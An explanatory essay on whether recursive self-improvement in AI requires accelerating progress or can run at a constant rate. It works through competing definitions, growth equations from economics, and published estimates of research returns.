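# Does recursive self-improvement require AI progress to accelerate, or can it run at a constant rate?

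## What recursive self-improvement means, and what a steady rate means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to create more capable AI systems, which then help to create still more capable ones. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that people would never need to invent anything else. He had already sketched the idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), where he imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

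The term "recursive self-improvement" came later than the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and by 2007 he was defining it as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the term's origin unclear but credits Yudkowsky with popularizing it.

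Yudkowsky's use of "recursion" does not require acceleration. In December 2008, in the discussion under *Strong Recursion*, he told the economist Robin Hanson that "'Recursion' is not accelerating growth". He meant a change in what drives the improvement. Without recursion, a system's ability y is a function of time, y = F(t), because people improve the system on their own schedule. With recursion, the speed of improvement depends on the ability already reached, dy/dt = F(y). The equation allows F to take any shape, and if F is constant, ability rises at the same rate indefinitely. Yudkowsky's example of a loop that doesn't produce sustained improvement was the self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code into efficient machine instructions and can do the same to its own code. He did think a steady rate was improbable in practice. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes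 his view that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". That is a forecast about F, so someone who rejects it can still use the term.

By 2013, Yudkowsky was treating Good's "unquestionably" as an open question about how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketched a range of answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", extra effort yields less and less, and progress peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he loosely ascribes to Hanson, growth stays roughly exponential, as the world economy's has been for decades, and moves only gradually to a higher rate. In an "intelligence explosion", AI growth curves rise far above any in human history. Yudkowsky illustrated the self-improvement loop with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each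 neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The pile shows that a process can feed on its own output and still keep a constant doubling time, but it doesn't prove anything about AI, and Yudkowsky warned against reading it as an argument by analogy.

Today AI helps build its successors mainly by writing code and running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Engineers give Claude a goal and it finds the method. It also carries out experiments specified by researchers, at least as well as a skilled person would, and checks proposed code changes for bugs. People still choose which problems to work on and which results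 to trust. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) mentions other routes, including AI that designs better chips, makes the next model's training more efficient, or reworks its own harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory. Each of these routes is a loop, and one trip around it, from a model to the successor it helped build, is a generation.

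### Three definitions in use

Everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" means that what AI models can do has some effect on how models get better, but people disagree about how much feedback is enough to count. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, have sorted uses of the term into three groups.

The loosest usage counts any feedback in which AI contributes to its own improvement. METR's researchers find this usage in remarks by Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. Ord adopts it openly, applying the term even where humans still do almost all of the work or where the gains "quickly fizzle out". On this reading RSI has plainly begun, but the term distinguishes little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology in history could be described as contributing to its own improvement.

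Some writers also require that the system get better *at improving*. LessWrong's page (which METR's researchers put in the any-feedback group) contrasts an agent that merely improves itself, producing a "linear succession of improvements", with one that improves its ability to improve and so takes ever larger steps. Engineers who build self-modifying agents make a similar distinction. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that RSI has to extend to the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the system. It adds that gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next. This weakens LessWrong's inference that the steps will keep growing, because if each round of problems is harder than the last, a better improver may be just enough to keep the steps the same size.

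Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they write that "we are not there yet". Clark is less strict in a newsletter quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), where he separates this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" kind, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

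Fully automating AI research does not necessarily speed it up. If a laboratory replaced its whole research staff with AI systems that did the same work at the same pace, it would have RSI in the full-automation sense, but its models would improve at the same rate as before. Progress could even slow after the switch. Cunningham's collection includes forecaster Ajeya Cotra's term "adequacy", for the point when machines can first keep a sector going without people, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". Good's argument goes directly from machines that can design machines to an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues object to that step. The explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for some scarce input.

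The strictest usage requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. METR's researchers attribute this usage to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published there, he sets three conditions: the loop is closed, so that models keep producing better models; it amplifies itself, so that the next models bring "even bigger improvements than the current ones"; and it keeps running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert says that such a loop leads to an intelligence explosion, which supports METR's reading, but his conditions don't require super-exponential growth. If one model raises a score from 100 to 110 and the next raises it from 110 to 121, the second improvement is bigger, though the growth rate is 10% both times.

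Only the super-exponential definition includes acceleration. Someone who uses it can correctly say that there is no RSI without acceleration, but only because of how they define the term. Under the any-feedback and full-automation definitions, the loop can run whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down.

Much of the public dispute is therefore about what the term RSI means. Commentators could agree on all the facts about a mid-2026 laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people choose the goals, yet describe it differently. Ord would say that RSI is under way there, while Favaro and Clark would say that it has not arrived. Lambert would avoid the term and call it "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to development but friction reduces the gains.

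They do disagree about whether progress will accelerate. Lambert expects it to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because research requires balancing many goals at once and each extra agent adds less than the one before. Favaro and Clark think that even a conservative reading of Anthropic's evidence "implies compounding acceleration", because people who only set directions can steer far more work. A definition of RSI can't settle this disagreement. To keep the question of acceleration separate from the question of what RSI means, Cunningham and colleagues avoid using RSI as a technical term. They ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone would be enough to speed up progress in AI, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power.

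### Two ambiguities in "constant rate"

Suppose one model scores 100 on some scale of capability and its successor scores 110. If progress is steady, the next model might score 120, because each generation adds 10 points, or 121, because each generation adds 10%. The gap grows with every generation. Twenty-five generations after the first model, the score would be 350 with the fixed amount and about 1,083 with the fixed percentage.

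What counts as acceleration also depends on this choice. In the series 100, 110, 121, the steps grow from 10 points to 11, which is speeding up in everyday speech, but the percentage growth stays at 10%. One person could therefore report an acceleration and another a constant rate from the same three scores. In the series 100, 110, 120, the steps are equal, but the percentage growth falls from 10% to about 9%.

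The philosophical version of Good's argument has the same ambiguity. In 2010 David Chalmers named the premise that Good had left unstated the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a system at intelligence level 100 can design one at 110. If a designer that is 10% better can design a system that is 10% better, the system at 110 will design one at 121. Yudkowsky quotes a 2012 wording by Chalmers in which an increase of a given size in the designer yields an increase of the same size in what it designs. Taken literally, that gives 120. The percentage gain doesn't rise from one generation to the next under either wording, yet both series eventually pass any given level. Part of Good's conclusion, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, can therefore come true at a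 steady rate, but a steady rate is not enough for an explosion.

"Constant" is also ambiguous because it can mean constant per generation or constant per year, and the two are the same only if every generation takes equally long. If the step from 100 to 110 takes a year and the step from 110 to 121 takes six months, the gain per generation stays at 10% while the yearly rate rises from 10% to 21%. Yearly progress can therefore accelerate with equal gains per generation if generations get shorter, or stay constant with growing gains if they get longer.

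For comparing trends, the most useful definition of a constant rate is the same percentage growth each year. This growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. If growth accelerates, the yearly percentage rises and the line bends upwards. The table continues the same series for each type of growth, with each generation taking one year.

| Type of growth | What happens each year | Score after 100 and 110 |
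|---|---|---|
| Linear | The score rises by the same amount | 120 |
| Exponential | The score rises by the same percentage | 121 |
| Super-exponential | The percentage itself keeps rising | Above 121: for example 132, after rises of 10% and 20% |
| Hyperbolic | The percentage rises so fast that the score would reach infinity at a finite date | Also above 121; three scores are too few to tell it from other super-exponential growth |

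Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into twice the time of the first, so the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Not all super-exponential growth does this. Ord gives the example of double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite on every date. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called the finite kind a "Type I" growth explosion and the kind that reaches infinity "Type II". Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbolic model can fit a long stretch of progress well and then fail before the date when it predicts infinity, because of some limit that the equation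 left out.

The type of growth a self-improvement loop produces depends on how strongly better models speed up research relative to how quickly further progress gets harder.

### What the scores measure

The "100" in these examples has no known natural unit, so researchers use several stand-ins. Some measure what goes into a model, and others measure what comes out.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If better methods halve the computing power needed, efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to that level by a factor of 700, an average of roughly 2.5-fold a year. *Effective compute* is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the computing power a developer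 spends on training, so doubling both quadruples it.

On the output side, the research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). METR's *time horizon* is the time a skilled human would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Cunningham and colleagues say that both metrics are common and that both have flaws.

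Favaro and Clark's figures for the time horizon show that whether progress is accelerating can depend on whether growth is measured in amounts or percentages. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The first year added less than an hour and a half and the second added ten and a half hours, but in multiples, growth fell from about 22-fold to 8-fold. These three models alone therefore show a slowdown in multiples, the stricter measure. The essay bases its claim that progress is accelerating on the longer trend across many models, in which the doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four. Growth therefore rose from roughly 3.3-fold a year to 8-fold, which counts as acceleration by either measure.

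## The condition under which feedback makes progress fade, hold steady or speed up

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrated the simplest closed loop with a bond. Suppose a $1,000 bond pays 10% a year. If its owner spends the interest, the bond pays $100 every year, and the total received rises in a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows to $2,594 in ten years, and the yearly payment rises from $100 to $236 by the tenth year. Yudkowsky wrote the first case as y = m·t and the second as dy/dt = m·y, which has the exponential solution y = e^(m·t). Closing the loop makes growth exponential instead of linear, while the interest rate stays at 10%.

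Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to either stall or grow explosively, rather than compound steadily like a bond. He pointed out that human brains have stayed roughly the same while human knowledge has grown exponentially or faster. If researchers of constant ability produce an exponential curve, it would be odd to get the same curve from researchers who keep improving. For example, he did not expect computing speeds to keep doubling at regular intervals, as in Moore's Law, once the improving computers did the research.

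The weakness of this example is that the chip industry kept hiring more researchers, even though they may not have become cleverer. Ord notes that sustaining Moore's Law has taken growing amounts of labour and capital. AI labour might only replace that growth. Whether it does more depends on how fast research gets harder, and an equation from growth economics makes this relationship precise.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

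In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new ideas, and several recent models of RSI start from it. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Jones's equation is then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and the cost of coordination, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

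growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays the same and the growth rate falls as A rises. Efficiency still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available to run it, C, multiplied by its efficiency, so L = C·A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. (This assumes that better methods make models cheaper to run in the same proportion as they make them cheaper to train.) Putting C·A in place of L gives

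growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, the outcome depends only on λ and β. A 1% improvement in efficiency supplies 1% more AI labour, which raises the growth rate by about λ%. The same improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate by about β%. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, fades if λ is smaller, and continues at a constant rate if the two are equal, as with the bond.

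The table shows how growth changes when efficiency starts out tripling each year. With λ − β = 0.2, every tenfold rise in A multiplies the logarithmic growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so after the first tenfold rise efficiency grows 5.7-fold a year. With λ − β = −0.2, every tenfold rise multiplies that rate by about 0.63, so after the first one efficiency doubles each year.

| λ − β | Yearly growth at the start | After a tenfold rise in A | After a hundredfold rise in A | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the second tenfold rise |
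|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3-fold | 5.7-fold | 15.8-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 0 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| −0.2 | 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |

In the accelerating case, growth is hyperbolic, and A would reach infinity after about four and a half years if the equation held that long. In the fading case, efficiency still rises a hundredfold in about seven years, although the feedback is too weak to keep the growth rate from falling.

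Ord points out that the substitution L = C·A describes an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

Papers on this subject use the letter r in two ways. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use it for the returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, this is λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent of A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Eth and Davidson's r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, Eth and Davidson's r doubles to 3, but Ord's is still 1.2,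 so a tenfold rise in A speeds up growth by the same factor as before. From here on, r means Eth and Davidson's ratio.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that growth can become hyperbolic if r is above 1, and that progress gradually slows if r is below 1. But r is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges are wide and lie on both sides of 1, and the data on research inputs and outputs are poor. Ho and Whitfill find an intelligence explosion driven by software alone hard to rule out, but this does not mean they find it likely.

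### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation with AI labour assumes that AI has replaced every human researcher. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers laboratories where people and AI work together. They draw the research process as a diagram in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop through which efficiency affects its own improvement, then add up the results. With outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates if the sum is above 1, holds a constant rate if it is 1, and fades if it is below 1.

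Jones's equation is a special case. Efficiency affects further improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the supply of AI labour, with an elasticity of λ. These elasticities add up to 1 − β + λ, which is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

The general condition can include many more links. For example, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which improve the models further. Such economic loops make acceleration easier to reach, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower and leave them out when they put numbers into the condition.

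For that calculation, they rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. One is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. When growth is steady, this equals r. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips, so they set the ratio at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

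Another factor is how much capability increases with efficiency. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of training compute rises by 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so one ECI point takes about 15% more effective compute (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, the research effort added by one more ECI point has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%. Each point has to raise research effort by as large a percentage as the increase in effective compute needed to gain it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if the upgrade made its research about 15% more productive.

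Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this factor, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies the model), Anthropic's engineers put their uplift at about 4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If those 16 points multiplied productivity by 4, each point raised it by about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09), well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of nearly 12 over the same 16 points.

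A result below the threshold means that AI progress would slow if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. It does not mean that AI contributes little, or that progress is slowing now, while both numbers are still growing fast.

Some of the inputs probably make the 9% too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers very probably overestimated their uplift, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Speeding up human tasks also raises total research output by less than the uplift, because research needs computing power as well as labour. The comparison also mixes two models, since the engineers' answers come from the Mythos Preview system card and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

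But 9% is an average over a period in which the return was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 points raised the uplift only to 1.3, and the next 8 raised it to 4, the recent return would be about 14% per point, almost at the threshold.

The conclusion depends even more on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. The figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages together, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With tenfold growth, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining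 acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has also grown tenfold a year, the return to research goes back to 1 and the threshold to 15%.

Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt any single rate. Much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few changes that have more effect in larger training runs. So it may be a mistake to treat all of it as new algorithms that AI researchers could produce faster.

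Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate the missing factor, using laboratory spending. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the factor equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well greater capability substitutes for more copies. In older data, that number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the factor reaches 15% only if AI researchers take up about half of the research budget. Laboratories do not publish that share, so this method cannot show whether the factor is that high.

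### Numbers of AI researchers and the work they can do

Jones's equation counts research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into many tasks, each necessary to some degree. He distinguishes progress in efficiency, which makes AI cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, from progress in capability, which increases the share of tasks it can do.

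Tadepalli finds that, with computing power and human staff fixed, acceleration lasts only if the computing power AI needs per task falls fast enough and the share of tasks it can do grows fast enough. If AI only needs less computing power, the tasks that still require people limit research output. With his estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another, an AI that can do half of the tasks can raise output to at most about 6 times what the human staff would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labour. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the limit rises, but the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more work.

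Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and the lower one determines whether growth accelerates in the long run. Tadepalli estimates r for capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, using the growth of METR's time horizon and data on how long research tasks take people. He estimates r for efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew each input at random from its uncertainty distribution, acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the limiting factor in 80%.

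The rate of efficiency progress, which also decided the outcome in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty here. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's probability near one half is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is too weak today. They study how much research gains from a slightly better model now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli considers the long run, assuming that current trends continue and AI takes over ever more tasks, although his model never reaches full automation. The loop could be below the threshold in 2026 and above it later. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for training and experiments, and that need could prevent an acceleration even if both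 of his conditions hold.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the threshold between fading and accelerating progress as a critical point, a term from physics. In the model, a small gain in AI capability makes later research more productive. Some of this benefit is lost, for example when AI-written work fails its tests or waits for human review. The gain also makes the next one harder to find. Burtsev divides the benefit that survives by the added difficulty and calls the result a reproduction number. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if this number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1.

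Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks, so a steady rise on his scale means that cost changes at a constant percentage rate. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the benefit is λ and the added difficulty is β, so the reproduction number is the same as r. Burtsev's analysis adds three things to the threshold.

The speed of progress, such as the slope of a benchmark trend, is poor evidence of how strong the feedback is or whether the loop amplifies itself. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds everything up without changing the reproduction number. A rich laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.7 can progress quickly, while another at 1.1 may at first look like ordinary research, particularly if its development cycles are long.

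An amplifying loop can also stop amplifying. Burtsev gives an example in which a research approach has a limit, and the difficulty of further progress is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four-fifths of the way there. Suppose the benefit from each gain stays at 3. The reproduction number then starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit and reaches 0.75 halfway. Growth would speed up for the first third and then slow down. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

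Finally, laboratories can amplify one another's progress through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. In Burtsev's calculation, leaving delays aside, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. A laboratory that measures only its own loop might therefore underestimate the feedback in the industry.

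### Whether a constant rate is a knife-edge

With outside inputs fixed, all of these models produce a lasting constant rate at only one value, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Nothing obvious connects how much research effort is lost to duplication with how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if λ and β were exactly equal. Yudkowsky had made the same point informally, writing that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would let an AI pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole".

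A reader called Phil replied that Yudkowsky could not reject precise mathematical forecasts of self-improvement and still call one outcome unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that predicting the exact path of the asteroid Apophis is a different problem from estimating the size of the region, or keyhole, it must pass through to hit Earth. For self-improvement, he said, the keyhole was the range of speeds between too slow to matter and too fast for people to follow. He argued that progress would fall outside that range because human timescales are a small part of what is possible.

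That answer concerns how fast AI improves, not whether its growth rate changes. The bond equation allows any interest rate, and another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that it contains no keyhole and no line between fast and slow. Phil added that AI would start on a human timescale anyway, since people would do the early work and make the parts.

The knife-edge argument is stronger as a claim about the shape of growth, but it rules out only a rate that stays exactly constant. A loop close to the threshold changes speed slowly, so its rate can stay roughly constant for several years. That requires much less of a coincidence than staying exactly constant indefinitely. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, a tenfold increase in cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 17%. If efficiency had been tripling each year, it would then grow 3.6-fold a year. Existing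 estimates of current efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so nobody could reliably detect such a change.

The argument also assumes that λ and β are fixed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change, and they show how this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement to it could bring the total below 50. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement it adds only about 0.09%. The feedback therefore weakens as the process improves, but it could strengthen again if AI learned to improve the other process.

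If elasticities change over time, the same loop can accelerate for a while and then slow down, so a loop does not have to either stall or accelerate without limit. A constant rate is still not the natural result. If the total elasticity rises from 0.6 to 1.2 as AI takes over more research, it passes through 1, the value that gives a constant rate, but nothing in the equations keeps it there.

Ord argues that the knife-edge comes largely from choosing an equation in which growth depends on a fixed power of A. He finds it plausible that an acceleration would settle into a new, faster exponential once the time between generations could shrink no further.

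Growth in computing power can also hold the rate steady, so the knife-edge appears only if C is fixed. Suppose the computing power available to AI researchers triples every year, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.8. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to C^0.4 · A^(−0.4), which stays constant when A grows as fast as C. If efficiency more than triples in a year, ideas get harder to find faster than the added computing power can offset, and growth slows. If it less than triples, growth picks up. Growth therefore returns to threefold a year from either side. For any positive λ below β, it likewise settles at some steady rate.

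The feedback still raises the growth rate in this case. If the research were done by people, whose numbers also tripled each year but didn't grow faster when algorithms improved, efficiency would settle at a growth rate of about 1.7-fold a year. AI labour raises that to threefold, without any lasting acceleration, as long as computing power keeps tripling.

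## Why a constant rate of progress may need a growing contribution from AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each Moore's Law doubling of computer chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase, over about 45 years, is growth of between 6% and 7% a year. If each doubling takes two years, it needs about 14% more researchers than the one before. In the other industries, products and firms the paper examined, research effort also rose while progress per researcher fell.

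Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how density would have grown if the industry had kept the same number of researchers as in the early 1970s. Suppose density doubled every two years at the start and researchers never duplicated one another's work (λ = 1). After 45 years, a doubling would take almost eight years, and density would have risen about 1,500-fold, compared with about 6 million-fold if it had kept doubling every two years. With a fixed research effort, the curve therefore flattens on a logarithmic scale, so if a trend has stayed straight on that scale for years, some input has probably been growing.

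### How fast research effort has to grow

Let R stand for research effort, the combined input from people, AI labour and computing power for experiments. Jones's equation is then

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate stays the same only if the added effort exactly offsets the added difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A. Dividing by β gives the steady-state result:

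growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the formula to the whole economy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, and research effort grows by about 4% a year, so technology improves by 1.25% a year. Permanently doubling technology's growth rate would require research effort to keep growing twice as fast.

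Inputs at AI laboratories have grown much faster than 4% a year. Tadepalli cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and that headcount across AI laboratories grew 2.4-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues list growth rates of 3.3-fold a year for the world's stock of AI chips and, since 2010, four- to fivefold a year for the computing power used to train notable models.

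The growth of research effort, R, is an average of the growth of its inputs, weighted by their importance. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff are given that weight and chips the rest, research effort grew about 2.9-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an estimate for OpenAI that gives staff a weight of about two thirds, which lowers the result to 2.6-fold. In the same estimate, λ/β is about 0.95. Staff and chips alone would then produce efficiency growth of 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year, close to the common estimate of threefold for pretraining.

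These figures are rough, since headcount includes people who do no research and the world's chips are only a proxy for one laboratory's. But they suggest that the straight trend in efficiency needed little help from AI in the years they cover, and that it can't continue in the same way for long. A laboratory with 5,000 employees that grew 2.3-fold a year would employ about 320,000 people after five years. If hiring slows and chips don't make up the difference, either efficiency growth slows too or AI has to supply the missing growth in research effort.

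### A single jump in uplift and an uplift that keeps growing

AI can supply that growth only if its contribution keeps rising. Suppose staff and chips triple research effort every year, λ and β are both 0.5, and efficiency also triples every year. A laboratory then adopts a model that multiplies its whole research effort by 4, and no later model raises that multiplier. At first, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency doubles (4^0.5 = 2), so efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. The growth rate then falls back toward threefold a year, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner while staff and chips still grow only threefold a year.

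| Year after the jump | Growth of efficiency during the year | Efficiency at year's end, compared with no jump | Uplift needed by year's end to keep growth at ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1-fold | 2.0 times | 12 |
| 2 | 4.1-fold | 2.8 times | 36 |
| 3 | 3.5-fold | 3.3 times | 108 |
| 4 | 3.3-fold | 3.6 times | 324 |
| 5 | 3.2-fold | 3.7 times | 972 |

Efficiency ends up permanently four times as high as it would have been without the jump, a head start of about 15 months, but its growth rate eventually returns to threefold. With a smaller β, the boost would last longer because ideas would get harder to find more slowly.

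If the uplift instead doubled every year, research effort would grow sixfold a year, and since λ/β is 1 in this example, efficiency growth would settle at sixfold a year too. People outside the laboratory would see the growth rate rise for a few years and then level off above its old level. For growth to keep accelerating while staff and chips grow at their old pace, the uplift has to rise by a larger percentage each year.

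### Three laboratories with the same trend

If staff and chips stop growing as fast, or problems get harder, the new line may be no steeper than the old one. The table shows three hypothetical laboratories that each triple efficiency every year. It gives the annual growth in each laboratory's inputs and the rate at which its efficiency growth would eventually settle if the AI uplift stopped rising.

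| Laboratory | Staff and chips | AI uplift | Research effort | λ/β | Efficiency growth if uplift stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds nothing | 3-fold | None | 3-fold | 1 | 3-fold |
| AI replaces slower hiring and chip growth | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 1.5-fold |
| Harder problems absorb AI's help | 3-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold | 0.61 | 2-fold |

If AI contributes nothing to research, the rate of progress depends entirely on budgets for people and chips. AI progress does not feed back into itself, and the laboratory could switch off its coding agents without slowing down.

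Where AI makes up for slower hiring and chip growth, the feedback is strong and the laboratory depends on it. After five years, the uplift from AI has risen 32-fold, yet efficiency has grown just as it has in the laboratory that gets nothing from AI. If the first laboratory's models stopped becoming more useful to researchers, its efficiency growth would fall towards 1.5-fold a year.

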